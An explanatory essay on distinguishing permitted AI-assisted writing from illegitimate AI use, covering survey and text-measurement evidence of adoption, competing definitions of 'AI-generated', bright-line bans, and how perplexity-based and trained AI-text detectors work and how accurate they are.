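# Telling illegitimate AI use from legitimate AI use when most work is AI-assisted

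## How AI use became ordinary, and why that weakens it as a warning sign

Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or code on request, came into everyday use after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Some uses are illegitimate because they break a rule, deceive someone entitled to know, or replace work that a person had to do. Universities, journals, publishers and lawmakers try to tell these uses from acceptable ones. Their early rules mostly treated any sign of AI as grounds for suspicion, which made sense while few honest people used the tools. Many honest people now use them to correct grammar, translate, outline and check their work, so a sign of AI is much weaker evidence of wrongdoing.

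Suppose two students are assigned the same essay. Ana reads the sources, works out an argument and writes it up in her second language, then has a chatbot correct the grammar and smooth the phrasing. Ben pastes the essay question into the same chatbot and hands in the result. Ana's essay is AI-assisted, meaning that she used AI for part of the work. Ben's is AI-generated, meaning that an AI system produced most of its substance and wording, though institutions draw the boundary between the two in different places. A test for AI involvement comes back positive for both essays, and both results are correct. A more accurate test would give the same results, so it wouldn't help the lecturer find out whether each student did the work.

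Even that depends on what the work was. If Ana is taking a language course that grades grammar, the chatbot did the graded part for her. If Ben's course teaches students to get good results from chatbots, he may have followed the instructions exactly.

Authorship also has two parts, writing the prose and having the ideas. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a study of how well leading AI models can identify the author of a text, treats them as separate questions. Ana had the ideas and wrote most of the prose, and Ben did neither. If a student took the whole argument from a chatbot but wrote it up unaided, software would find little evidence in the wording. Researchers who study AI use at scale have the same difficulty. Bu and He, whose work The Scientist reported, estimated how much of the text in more than a million research papers was probably AI-written, and found more of it in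 papers whose authors came from non-English-speaking countries. They thought AI might be lowering translation barriers for those authors. They also acknowledged that their model had limited ability to distinguish language polishing, as in Ana's case, from outright generation, as in Ben's.

### Detectors, marking and disclosure

Information about AI use in a text comes from detectors, marking and disclosure. A detector is software that estimates, from the text alone, whether an AI system wrote it. Marking is a machine-readable sign of AI origin, such as a watermark or signed metadata, that a tool attaches as it produces the content. Disclosure is a statement by the author or publisher about how they used AI. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) opens with a disclosure that the model GPT-5.6 Sol helped to find examples and legal precedents, recall words that the author could define but not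 remember, and assemble the bibliography, and that all of the writing was human. A statement that specific would distinguish Ana from Ben, provided that Ben told the truth.

Institutions use detectors to identify AI-written text. A detector typically gives each text a score, and whoever runs it picks a threshold above which it flags a text. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector flags, and the false negative rate is the share of AI-written texts that it misses. Raising the threshold lowers the first rate but raises the second, so neither means much without the other. The detector company unslop (2026) set its threshold for scientific papers by scoring papers from 2021 and 2022, which it could treat as human-written because they predate ChatGPT. It chose the score that exactly 0.4% of them exceeded. The company reports that the detector catches 85% of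 AI-written academic text at that threshold, a false negative rate of 15%.

Even a low false positive rate can affect many students. Do (2026), in *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, describes how Vanderbilt University in the United States came to switch off the AI detector sold by Turnitin, a company that checks student work. Turnitin had reported a false positive rate of about 1%. Vanderbilt had put about 75,000 papers through Turnitin's software in the previous year. At that rate, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 papers if students had written all 75,000 themselves, and fewer otherwise. Do, who runs an education technology company, also points out that no single accuracy figure holds across tools, samples and settings.

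Neither rate covers Ana's essay, which is permitted AI-assisted work. One rate measures how often a detector flags purely human text by mistake, and the other measures how often it misses AI-written text, so a detector could have excellent scores on both and still flag most students like her. Her case needs a separate measure, the assisted flag rate, which is the share of permitted AI-assisted texts that a detector flags. How much this rate matters depends on the base rate of people like Ana, meaning how common they are in the population before anyone applies a test.

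### How common AI use is

*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a poll of 1,054 full-time British undergraduates that the Higher Education Policy Institute, a UK think tank, commissioned in December 2025. It found that 95% had used AI in at least one way, and 94% had used it to help with assessed work, up from just over half two years earlier. The students' uses varied a great deal, as did their views on what was acceptable.

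| Use of AI for assessed work | Have done it | Consider it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 61% | 58% |
| Summarising an article | 49% | 50% |
| Suggesting ideas for research | 40% | 46% |
| Structuring their thoughts | 39% | 43% |
| Generating text, then editing it before including it | 25% | 23% |
| Including AI-generated text directly | 12% | 15% |

The most common uses leave no AI text in the essay for a detector to find. A student who asks a chatbot to explain inflation and then writes about it has used AI, but every word is the student's own. Ben's kind of use is much rarer, though 12% of students had put AI text straight into assessed work, up from 3% in 2024. Ana's kind is harder to measure because Stephenson and Armstrong did not offer language correction as an answer when they asked about assessed work. In a separate question about AI use for any purpose, 37% of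 students said they had used it to enhance or edit their writing and 31% for translation or language support. So the 94% figure is a reliable measure of how many students use AI somewhere in their assessed work, but not of how many essays contain AI wording.

Evidence of AI use in research papers comes from what authors disclose and what other people can measure in the text. Disclosure has risen very fast in mathematics. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026) found that the share of mathematics papers acknowledging AI on arXiv, where researchers post work before peer review, rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. About 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. A month later, De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, checked all 152 new arXiv submissions in two fields over one working week. Authors reported using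 AI for the mathematics in 53 papers and only for language, typesetting or figures in 8, so 40% disclosed some use. Six papers stated that no AI had been used, and the remaining 85 had no statement.

Those 85 make disclosure hard to use as a measure of AI use. Authors who disclose nothing may have used no AI, may have used it and seen no reason to mention it, or may have preferred not to mention it. De Bie suspects that the reported third understates how many mathematicians use AI for the mathematics itself, and advises authors who used no AI to say so too.

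Astronomy papers appear to disclose only a small fraction of language-model use. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, counted 38 words that language models favour, such as "delve", "underscore" and "pivotal", in the full text of 207,111 papers from 2015 to mid-2026. They used papers from before 2020 to measure how often these words appear in unassisted prose, and 392 papers with declared language-model use to measure the rate in assisted prose. By fitting a mixture of the two to the remaining papers, they estimated that 54% of the 2025 papers carried a language-model trace. Only 0.81% of the 2025 papers disclosed using a language model, or about one for every 66 papers with a trace. Almost all of the declarations gave grammar, clarity or language editing as the purpose.

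The 54% estimate is uncertain because it depends on how often astronomers would write "pivotal" today if chatbots had never appeared, which nobody has been able to observe since November 2022. Saad and Ting tried three assumptions about it, which gave figures from 54% to about 80%, and the estimate stayed at or above 36% when they also varied the calibration and other choices. They stress that the result describes the population, not any one paper. Even the lowest of these estimates is more than forty times the disclosed share. The same imbalance appears across other disciplines. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reported that Peking University researchers examined more than 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed AI writing tools, although 70% of journals had clear rules on the matter.

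Some estimates of this share are higher and others are lower. Saad and Ting cite a study by Holzwarth and colleagues of 1.2 million biomedical papers, 89% of which showed an excess of the telltale vocabulary by late 2025. At its strict threshold, unslop flagged about a third of new arXiv papers across ten groups of fields. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because a lightly edited paper may use a few more telltale words than it otherwise would and still be far from reading as machine-written.

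Programmers were also using AI heavily two years ago. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) thought the adoption rates people report in surveys could be inaccurate or biased, so for *Who is using AI to code?* they trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in Python, a common programming language. They ran it on public contributions to GitHub, a site where developers share code. By December 2024, AI had written an estimated 30% of the functions from US contributors, 24% of those from Germany and 12% of those from China. The US share had been rising since 2020, so these figures are probably out of date.

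Surveys and text measurements give different results partly because people misreport their AI use, and partly because the two methods count different things. A survey can count someone as a user after a single use in a year, while a text measurement counts only documents whose wording was changed by AI. A mathematician who gets the key step of a proof from a model but writes the paper unaided would count in De Bie's table but might not be detected by Saad and Ting's method. An astronomer who has a chatbot tidy every paragraph and never mentions it would be detected by Saad and Ting's method but would not count in De Bie's table.

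The evidence does not yet show that nearly all legitimate work is AI-assisted. This is true for British undergraduates if any use counts, and probably for the prose of biomedical papers. In astronomy, the share was more than half in 2025. In mathematics, the disclosed share was still a minority in September 2026, and the undisclosed share is unknown.

An AI trace becomes weak evidence of dishonesty long before all honest writers use AI. If every dishonest essay carries a trace and 2% of honest ones do, finding one multiplies the odds of dishonesty by fifty. If half of the honest essays carry a trace, finding one only doubles the odds. Astronomy papers may already be close to the second case, and investigating them because of their vocabulary would mostly mean investigating people who had used AI to correct their English.

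### Deception, skipped work and unchecked errors

If the presence of AI is a poor guide to wrongdoing, it helps to specify the wrongdoing. Rules on AI tend to treat three wrongs as one, though each can occur without the others.

One way AI use can be wrong is by deceiving an audience. De Bie wrote individually to the researchers behind all 152 papers, partly in the hope of "a true human contact", and some of the replies were AI-generated. If sending them was wrong, it was because they let the reader believe a person had written them. Their contents could all have been true, and nobody had assigned them as an exercise. Disclosure removes this wrong completely, since a reader who knows how a message was produced is not misled about it.

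Disclosure does not fix the second wrong, which is skipping work that one was meant to do. If Ben had written "a chatbot produced this essay" at the top of the page, he would have deceived nobody, but he still would not have done the assignment. The essay might be good, but he would have skipped the reading and thinking that the lecturer set it to prompt or check. This wrong arises only where somebody cares who does the work as well as what results. A lecturer does, and so does an editor who asks a particular expert to review a manuscript, but a company that needs a working program usually does not mind who or what wrote it.

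Unchecked errors are another problem. *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (telescoper, 2026), a blog post by an editor at the *Open Journal of Astrophysics*, describes a huge influx of papers that use generative AI. The editor accepts competent scientists speeding up their work this way, but objects to people using it to produce "superficially plausible but scientifically flawed articles very quickly". Saad and Ting list fabricated references first among the known failures of unsupervised use. An author can disclose everything, work hard, and still publish a reference to a paper that does not exist. This harms whoever relies on the reference, just as it would if the author had invented it without any software.

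AI use can even be a sign of care. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) that many colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them, and that this sometimes catches serious mistakes. The post compares 656 arXiv papers from before August 2026 with 137 from August and September. The share with a major error, meaning one that requires reworking a central claim, fell from 5.95% to 1.46%. The share with no counterexample found to any of their claims rose from 36% to 61%. The later group is small, with only two papers behind the 1.46%, and the comparison can't establish that AI checking caused the improvement, because other things about the papers may also have changed. But if AI checking caused even part of it, an editor worried about errors has a reason to ask authors whether they used AI, and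 to be reassured if they did.

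## What "AI-generated" and "AI-manipulated" can mean

Deception, skipped work and unchecked errors concern how people make and present a piece, but rules usually classify the piece itself, as an "AI-generated" essay or an "AI-manipulated" photograph. Neither term has an agreed meaning. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, lists several possible meanings of "AI-generated" text: it still contains some words from a model, most of its words came from a model, a model wrote the first draft, the main argument came from a model, or the author could not have written it without a model. The same essay can meet some of these definitions but not others.

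A detector's accuracy can only be measured against a definition of "AI". Developers train and test detectors on texts already labelled "human" or "AI", and whoever labelled them applied a definition, stated or not. Schnell points out that a detector can reproduce those labels almost perfectly and still have little bearing on what its user wants to know. If the developers counted machine-polished essays as AI and a lecturer does not, the published error rates don't measure how often the detector is wrong by the lecturer's definition.

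### Five tests and six cases

Most definitions in use rely on one of five tests, or on a mixture of them.

- Contact: a work counts as AI-generated if anyone used an AI system at any point in making it, even if nothing the system produced remains.
- Quantity: it counts if AI produced or changed more than a stated share of the final words or pixels.
- Substance: it counts if AI supplied ideas that matter to the work, or changed its meaning.
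- Responsibility: it counts if no person has reviewed the work and answers for it.
- Deception: it counts if it would mislead its audience about something they rely on, such as who did the thinking or whether an event took place.

"AI-manipulated" content is existing content that AI has altered (in EU law, beyond standard editing), so the tests apply to the alteration. In the table, "yes" means the work counts as AI-generated or AI-manipulated under that test.

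| Case | Contact | Quantity | Substance | Responsibility | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell-check | Yes, if the checker uses AI | No | No | No | Only if someone is grading the spelling |
| AI translation of one's own text | Yes | Yes | No, if accurate | Only if the author can't or doesn't check it | Only if readers are judging the author's command of the language |
| AI rewriting of one's own draft | Yes | Usually | Only if the meaning shifts | No, if the author rereads it | Only if readers rely on the prose being the author's |
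| AI draft checked line by line | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes for a graded essay, rarely for a user manual |
| AI analysis written up by hand | Yes | No | Yes | Only if the writer didn't check the analysis | Yes, if readers credit the writer with the analysis |
| Photograph from which AI removed an object | Yes | No, if the object is small | Depends on the object | No, if the photographer answers for it | Often in news, rarely in a family album |

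The contact test gives practically the same result in every row, so it can't distinguish a corrected comma from a ghost-written essay. Quantity and substance give opposite results for the translation, where AI chose almost every word but the claims are all the author's, and for the handwritten analysis, where the author chose every word but AI did the analysis. The checked draft counts as AI-generated by quantity and substance but not by responsibility, the test that matters most to a reader worried about mistakes. The deception test depends on the audience, so posting the same file can be acceptable on one website and dishonest on another.

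In August 2026 two newspapers reached opposite conclusions about AI-assisted columns because they applied different tests. NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI* describes both cases. An economist ran a Wall Street Journal column by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller through the detector Pangram, which rated 100% of the text as AI. Druckenmiller replied "of course I used AI", but denied that AI had written the whole thing and said he had rejected many of its suggestions. Paul Gigot, the Journal's editorial page editor, defended the column as Druckenmiller's original argument and genuine opinion. Earlier that month the Financial Times had published a column by the Harvard professor Ricardo Hausmann. The newspaper later disclosed in a note that AI had condensed a longer draft before submission, and that its editorial code prohibits AI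 in the writing process.

The Journal applied a substance test, and the Financial Times applied something close to a contact test. Hausmann may well have used less AI than Druckenmiller, judging by what the two newspapers disclosed, but only Hausmann's column broke a rule. Gigot's position has a precedent in human ghostwriting. To Vima reports that Druckenmiller had written for the Journal before, likely with help from staff, and that Gigot regarded the ideas as Druckenmiller's own both times.

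### What evidence could settle each test

Chat logs or an admission can prove that AI was used, but almost nothing can rule it out, because many uses leave no AI text in the finished work. It is also unclear which tools count as AI. STM, a trade association of academic publishers, chose not to define AI unambiguously in its *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), because opinions vary on whether traditional spell-checkers and statistical software qualify. For doubtful cases, it recommends encouraging authors to say which tools they used and how.

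Software can sometimes estimate quantity from the text. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, trained a model on pairs of texts, each consisting of a human original and an AI-edited version. They aligned the words in each pair and scored every word of the edited version. A word that survived unchanged scored 0, a word that AI had inserted scored 1, and a replacement scored somewhere in between, with a higher score the further it was in meaning from the original word. The trained model predicts these scores for a new text without seeing an original, and averages them into an overall magnitude:

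S = Q × M

Here Q is the share of words that AI edited and M is the average strength of those edits. Suppose AI retouches 80 words of one 100-word paragraph at a strength of 0.2, and replaces 20 words of another at a strength of 0.8. S is 0.16 for both, so a rule with a single threshold on S would treat light polishing of most of a paragraph the same as heavy rewriting of a small part.

The word-level predictions are good but far from certain. Given a random edited word and a random unedited word, the model scores the edited one higher about 88% of the time. The method also ignores deletions, because deleted words don't appear in the finished text. If AI had condensed Hausmann's column only by cutting words, the true value of S would be zero, even though cuts can remove qualifications that an argument depends on.

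At least one conference has enforced a quantity test. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) reports that the position-paper track of NeurIPS 2026, a large machine-learning conference, rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) for substantial AI use. The organisers ran the detector Pangram over successive stretches of each paper and acted when it flagged a large enough share of them, which was half in the strictest case. They also considered authors' declarations of AI use and patterns in the submissions. The flagged share is a reasonable proxy for quantity, but it measures how much of the text reads as machine-written, and a machine may have written more or less than that.

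### AI ideas in human wording

It is much harder to tell from a text whether AI supplied its substance. For *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) recruited 17 computer science graduate students and faculty members to write 50 stories in person. They worked from outlines of AI-generated stories without seeing the stories themselves, so they were putting the AI's plots into their own words. Pangram 4 flagged all 50 of the AI originals but only 8% of the human retellings. By the usual standard for a detector, leaving the retellings unflagged was correct, because people had written the prose. But if a lecturer had set the exercise to see whether students could invent a plot, the detector would have missed almost every case.

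Rajendhran and colleagues built IdeaLens to detect whether a document's ideas came from a human or an AI. A language model first reduces the document to an outline of its claims, events and structure, which removes most of the original wording. IdeaLens then classifies the outline as human or AI. The researchers trained it on outlines of about a million web documents. Nobody has records of who had the ideas in those documents, so they used Pangram's classifications of the prose as labels, assuming that ideas and prose usually come from the same source. IdeaLens flagged 68% of the 50 retold stories.

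They also tested the reverse arrangement, in which people plan and AI writes. When people supplied only a topic, IdeaLens flagged 95% of the documents. When people supplied a full outline, IdeaLens flagged 7%, while Pangram 4 still flagged 92%. Ideas therefore leave some statistical trace, so the claim that nobody can read substance from a text is too strong. IdeaLens tends to treat a point as human if it names a source that a reader could look up or admits a drawback, and as AI if its details would fit any similar subject. It might therefore flag the work of a student whose own ideas are vague, though the study didn't test that.

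These results don't yet support accusations against individuals. The sample is small (50 stories by 17 people), and the margin of error on the main figure runs from 54% to 79%. IdeaLens gives only a human-or-AI verdict, which doesn't suit ideas that a person and a model developed together. For documents near its threshold, repeating the outline step five times gave the same verdict in only about half of cases. It detected between 51% and 79% of stories from four newer models.

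Rajendhran and colleagues also ran IdeaLens on Druckenmiller's column, and it gave a 98.3% probability that the ideas came from AI, above the 86.3% threshold. They caution that this is a prediction, not evidence of how he worked. But they note that Gigot offered no evidence from the writing process, such as chat logs, so the Journal's substance test depended on its trust in Druckenmiller.

Substance is easier to measure when many texts respond to the same material. Someone who suspects a peer review can have AI models review the same paper and compare the points they raise. *Sem-Detect* (2026) uses the fact that AI reviews of a paper share more claims with each other than human reviews do, including human reviews that AI has reworded. It misclassified fewer than 3.5% of the reworded human reviews as AI-generated. *PeerReveal* (2026), another detector for peer reviews, was more likely to label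 a review AI-generated as AI supplied more of its claims:

| Share of claims from AI | Reviews labelled AI-generated |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7.0% |
| 25% | 17.6% |
| 50% | 30.8% |
| 75% | 47.6% |
| 100% | 93.5% |

The steady rise shows that the detector responds to substance. Yet it missed more than half of the reviews in which AI had supplied three quarters of the claims, and reviews that mix the reviewer's own points with a chatbot's will often fall in that range. Saha and colleagues also found differences on average when they compared reviews with AI-written references, but the scores of AI-polished and fully AI-generated reviews overlapped too much to judge a single review. An essay on a topic the student chose would be even harder to judge, because the lecturer has no obvious set of AI essays to compare it with.

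### Evidence from outside the text

Altered photographs are easier to judge in one respect, because an original exists. Anyone who has both files can see what the AI removed and decide whether it mattered. The size of the edit doesn't settle this, since removing a litter bin from a picture of a summit may change as many pixels as removing a minister. A viewer who has only the altered file may have no way to know that anything is missing.

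Citing a paper that does not exist can show that nobody checked a work, but a text without such errors may also be unchecked. Responsibility requires a named person, ideally one who can explain and defend the work. Schnell used GPT-5.6 Pro to propose structures, find literature and write parts of early drafts of *Who Wrote This?*, then checked the sources, corrected errors, rewrote most sections and accepted full responsibility for the result. The essay counts as AI-generated by the contact test but not by the responsibility test. However, a signature only establishes who takes the blame, not whether that person read the work carefully.

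Evidence of deception comes mostly from what the assignment asked for, what the publication had promised its readers, and what those readers assumed. One category in the STM classification depends on this kind of deception. It covers AI-made data, images or text that an author presents as original research results from a non-machine source. An AI-generated graph might be harmless in an article about AI-generated graphs but fraudulent in a report of an experiment. Telling these cases apart requires laboratory records as well as the graph.

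Proving that a work meets one of the five tests doesn't prove misconduct. Schnell separates three questions: what kind of process produced a text, what connects it to a particular person, and whether that person kept to the permitted conditions. A student who is clearly the author of an essay may still have used a forbidden grammar tool.

### Grading AI use instead of asking yes or no

Since each test measures something different, under several schemes people describe their AI use instead of classifying the whole work. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) proposes contribution statements that can cover anything from a whole document to one paragraph. Xexéo argues that no single scale can work, because a passage may be AI-generated but fully reviewed, or traceable but poorly checked. The basic statement has entries for form, generation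 and evaluation. A longer version adds intent, control and traceability, which includes whether prompts, logs and earlier drafts still exist.

Statements this detailed take effort to write, and readers may not want a history of every paragraph. Xexéo cites Resnik and Hosseini, who would require disclosure only when the AI use was intentional, significant and relevant to judging the work. The coarser STM classification lists nine activities, including correcting language, drafting, translating, making illustrations and finding references. Each publisher decides whether to allow each one and whether authors must declare it. Knowledgespeak's *Global Reporting Standard for AI disclosure in research consultation opens* describes a follow-up effort to reduce differences between disciplines and regions.

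Universities more often use scales of permission, the best known of which is the AI Assessment Scale. *Positioning Generative Artificial Intelligence in STEM Assessment* (2026) lists its levels as No AI, AI planning, AI collaboration, Full AI and AI exploration. A lecturer picks a level for each task. The scale places planning below collaboration, although by the substance test a plan can be the larger contribution. *Structuring Transparency* (2026) adds that the scale specifies what students may do, and that a separate declaration has to record what they did.

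Such categories are now common. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (Ansari, 2026) coded 55 policy documents, mostly from universities, and found that 31 defined named categories of AI use while only 4 prohibited AI by default. Ansari chose the documents for variety and nearly half were British, so the counts don't represent universities in general.

Amazon's self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), distinguishes "AI-generated" from "AI-assisted" content. Cader (2023) reported the introduction of these categories in *New KDP Guidelines Require Participants to Acknowledge AI-Generated Content*. Under Amazon KDP's *Content Guidelines*, text, images or translations created by an AI tool are AI-generated, "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards", and the author must tell Amazon. Content is AI-assisted if the author created it and used AI to edit, refine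 or check it, or only to brainstorm. The author does not have to tell Amazon about AI-assisted content.

Amazon's rule makes the translation and the checked draft in the table AI-generated and the other four cases AI-assisted. The rule depends on who produced the first version of the wording or image, which is close to the first-draft definition on Schnell's list. This is simpler to apply than a percentage, but it has odd results. All 50 stories that people wrote from AI plots would be AI-assisted, with nothing to disclose, while a novelist who replaced almost every sentence of an AI draft would have to disclose it. Amazon would also have trouble checking who produced the first draft, since heavy revision can remove its traces.

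Graded schemes can also classify the same use of AI differently. STM classes heavy AI rewriting of an author's own draft as drafting, the same category as generating text from a prompt. Amazon KDP would probably class a book rewritten this way as AI-assisted, because the author created the content and AI improved it.

### A bright line, and who gets caught crossing it

Some institutions prefer a bright line, a rule so clear that nobody has to use judgement to apply it. The clearest example is a total ban on AI, which takes one sentence to state and is hard to argue with. A person caught with machine-written prose can't defend it by saying the ideas were their own, whereas under a substance test they could, and the institution usually couldn't show otherwise.

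Several conferences let reviewers use AI to polish their reviews but not to write them. Current detectors label some polished reviews as AI-generated, so enforcing this rule with a detector means accusing reviewers who obeyed it. Saha and colleagues therefore conclude that such rules are currently infeasible to enforce. If a conference bans AI completely, a polished review that the detector flags is a real violation, and the polished reviews it misses are minor violations.

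One objection to a total ban is that people constantly break it. In the British survey, 94% of undergraduates had used AI to help with assessed work. If all their universities had banned it, almost every student would be guilty, and punishment would depend on who attracted attention. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) add that a ban on all AI editing takes legitimate help away from multilingual and inexperienced writers, while people determined to cheat can buy software that disguises AI text.

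Detectors are also more likely to wrongly flag some people than others. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, shows that for any group of students, a detector's average false positive rate is at least the share of AI texts it catches minus the statistical distance between the group's writing and AI's. That distance runs from 0 (identical writing) to 1 (no overlap). If a detector catches 80% of AI texts and a group's distance is 0.6, it must wrongly flag at least 20% of that group's unaided work. Garland notes that nobody has measured these distances directly, but writers with a small vocabulary or a formulaic style are likely to be closer to AI than others. A total ban makes their position worse, because a student flagged for an unaided essay may well have used a chatbot to understand the reading, and so can't truthfully say that no AI was involved.

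Status affects the outcome too. Fortune (2026) contrasted Druckenmiller's experience with that of people who are not billionaires, for whom AI writing can be a career-ending scandal. Gigot said his test included whether the author had the standing and credibility to make the argument. An unknown writer with the same chat history might have failed that test.

A bright-line rule works best where someone can watch whether people follow it, as in a supervised exam. Elsewhere, institutions can make rules about things they can check. "Every reference must exist" is as clear as "no AI", and an editor can verify it without knowing how the author wrote the paper.

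## How AI-text detectors work, and their accuracy on wholly human or wholly AI text

Institutions that want to know how an author wrote something usually have only the finished text, so many run it through a detector. A detector's easiest task is to tell Ben's essay from that of a classmate who used no AI. Ana's essay is much harder to classify. The best commercial detectors now do the easiest task very well on passages of a few hundred words, but some free detectors that people still download flag almost everything as AI. Two studies of "AI detectors" can therefore reach opposite conclusions and both be right about the tools they tested.

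### From text to score

The language models behind chatbots estimate how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is, given the text before it. A detector can run a language model over an essay and record the probability the model assigns to each token in it. Chatbots mostly write by choosing likely tokens, so their prose tends to get higher probabilities than human prose.

The usual summary of these probabilities is perplexity. If a text has n words and the model gave them probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

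perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a sentence begins "She poured herself a" and continues "cup of tea". A model might give "cup" a probability of 0.4, "of" 0.8 and "tea" 0.4. Their product is 0.128, and the perplexity is about 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely words at each step. If the sentence continues "thimble of gin", with probabilities of 0.001, 0.8 and 0.08, the perplexity is 25. A detector does the same calculation over hundreds of words and treats a low result as a sign of AI.

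Some detectors use variations on this, such as measuring how high each word ranked among the model's candidates, or how much the perplexity varies from sentence to sentence, which developers call burstiness. Epoch AI, a research group that tested three commercial detectors in June 2026, describes GPTZero as relying on perplexity and burstiness.

Detectors that rely on perplexity can mistake human writing for AI text because people also write predictable prose, especially in technical fields or in a second language, as Schnell points out. An unusual topic causes the opposite error, because a chatbot's story about thimbles of gin will contain words that look improbable to a detector without the prompt.

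Likelihood comparisons try to correct for this. The detector Binoculars uses two language models and, according to *Humanized but Still True?* (2026), takes the ratio of perplexity to cross-perplexity. Cross-perplexity measures how improbable one model's predictions are under the other. An odd topic tends to raise both numbers, so the ratio changes less than perplexity alone would. DetectGPT makes many slightly altered copies of a text and compares their probabilities with the original's. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) explains that AI text tends to sit near a local peak of probability, so most small changes make it less likely. Changes to a human text tend to have more mixed effects on its probability. Fast-DetectGPT is a quicker method based on the same idea.

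None of these methods needs examples of AI writing to learn from, but their results depend heavily on which language model they use. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested Binoculars on passages in Kazakh. With one small model, it gave the machine-written passage the more AI-like score in 93% of human–machine pairs, but with another it did so in only 51%, about chance. A simple classifier that used 23 surface features, such as the spread of sentence lengths and the rate of punctuation, caught 79% of the machine passages, compared with 50% for the better version of Binoculars. However, the classifier also flagged about twice as many human passages.

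Classifiers of this kind learn from labelled examples. The developers collect human texts, have AI models write counterparts on the same subjects, and train software to tell the two groups apart. If the subjects differed, the software might learn to label essays on certain topics as AI. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) distinguishes classifiers that use human-chosen features, such as perplexity, from neural networks that learn directly from the text. The neural networks are usually slightly more accurate, but it is hard to explain why they flagged a particular essay, and their accuracy may drop sharply on new kinds of text. Pangram and Originality.ai are both trained classifiers. Pangram's developers also use "hard-negative mining", in which they find human texts that the detector mistakes for AI and train it further on those.

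A lecturer might also ask a chatbot whether AI wrote an essay. Hao calls this highly unreliable. In one 2025 experiment, GPT-4o recognised all 30 articles it had written, but only 57% of those by a more advanced model, o1-pro.

### Choosing a threshold

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) measured how much the choice of threshold matters. The study used 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Four leading AI models of mid-2025 each wrote a counterpart of similar length and content for every passage. The researchers then ran all the texts through Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and a free detector based on RoBERTa, an older language model.

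With its threshold at 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, Originality.ai wrongly flagged 0.27% of the human passages and missed 30% of those by the model Claude Opus 4. With the threshold at 0.9, it flagged 0.11% and missed 42%. Changing the threshold hardly affected GPTZero's results, and it flagged 0.71% of human passages at every setting, because few of its scores fell between the extremes.

A score of 0.5 also means different things on different detectors, and even on one detector in different genres. Originality.ai scored almost every AI-written novel excerpt higher than almost every human one, but many of the AI excerpts still scored very low. The best threshold for novels was 0.0032. At that threshold, the detector missed only 0.2% of Claude Opus 4's novel excerpts, so most of its apparent failures on them came from too high a threshold rather than an inability to tell the texts apart. However,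 Jabarian and Imas tuned these thresholds on the same passages they used for testing, so the tuned results are a best case.

They recommend that an institution start from the false positive rate it can tolerate, which they call a policy cap, and then adjust each detector to stay below it. Institutions can then compare how much AI text each detector misses, even if the detectors use different scales. Pangram was the only one of the four to meet a cap of 0.5% without losing much of its ability to catch AI text. At the strictest cap, 0.01%, it still missed only about 1% of passages from most models. But 0.01% of 1,992 passages is a fifth of a passage, so a detector could meet this cap only by having no false positives in the sample. Good evidence of a rate that low would require about 30,000 human texts with no false positives.

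### How accurate current detectors are

At a threshold of 0.5, Jabarian and Imas found the following error rates. The range in the last column covers the four AI models.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.00% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.71% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.11% | 2.7% to 37% |
| RoBERTa detector | 95% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

The RoBERTa detector misses little AI text because it flags nearly everything, including human writing. Raising its threshold to 0.9 only lowered its false positive rate to 90%. Its developers trained it on the output of GPT-2, a model from 2019. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* nevertheless lists a RoBERTa detector of this kind among the widely downloaded tools that an institution could deploy today.

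Epoch AI tested newer models and a harder task. It used 495 human-written passages of about 500 words each, all from before 2022, by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Three AI models wrote 297 passages from short prompts, such as a request for a story about a lost dog. For another 297, Epoch gave the model five passages by one of the human writers and asked for a new piece in the same style.

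| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 |
| Plain AI passages missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| AI imitations missed | 30 of 297 | 32 of 297 | 53 of 297 |
| Imitations of scientific writing missed | 25 of 99 | 24 of 99 | 29 of 99 |

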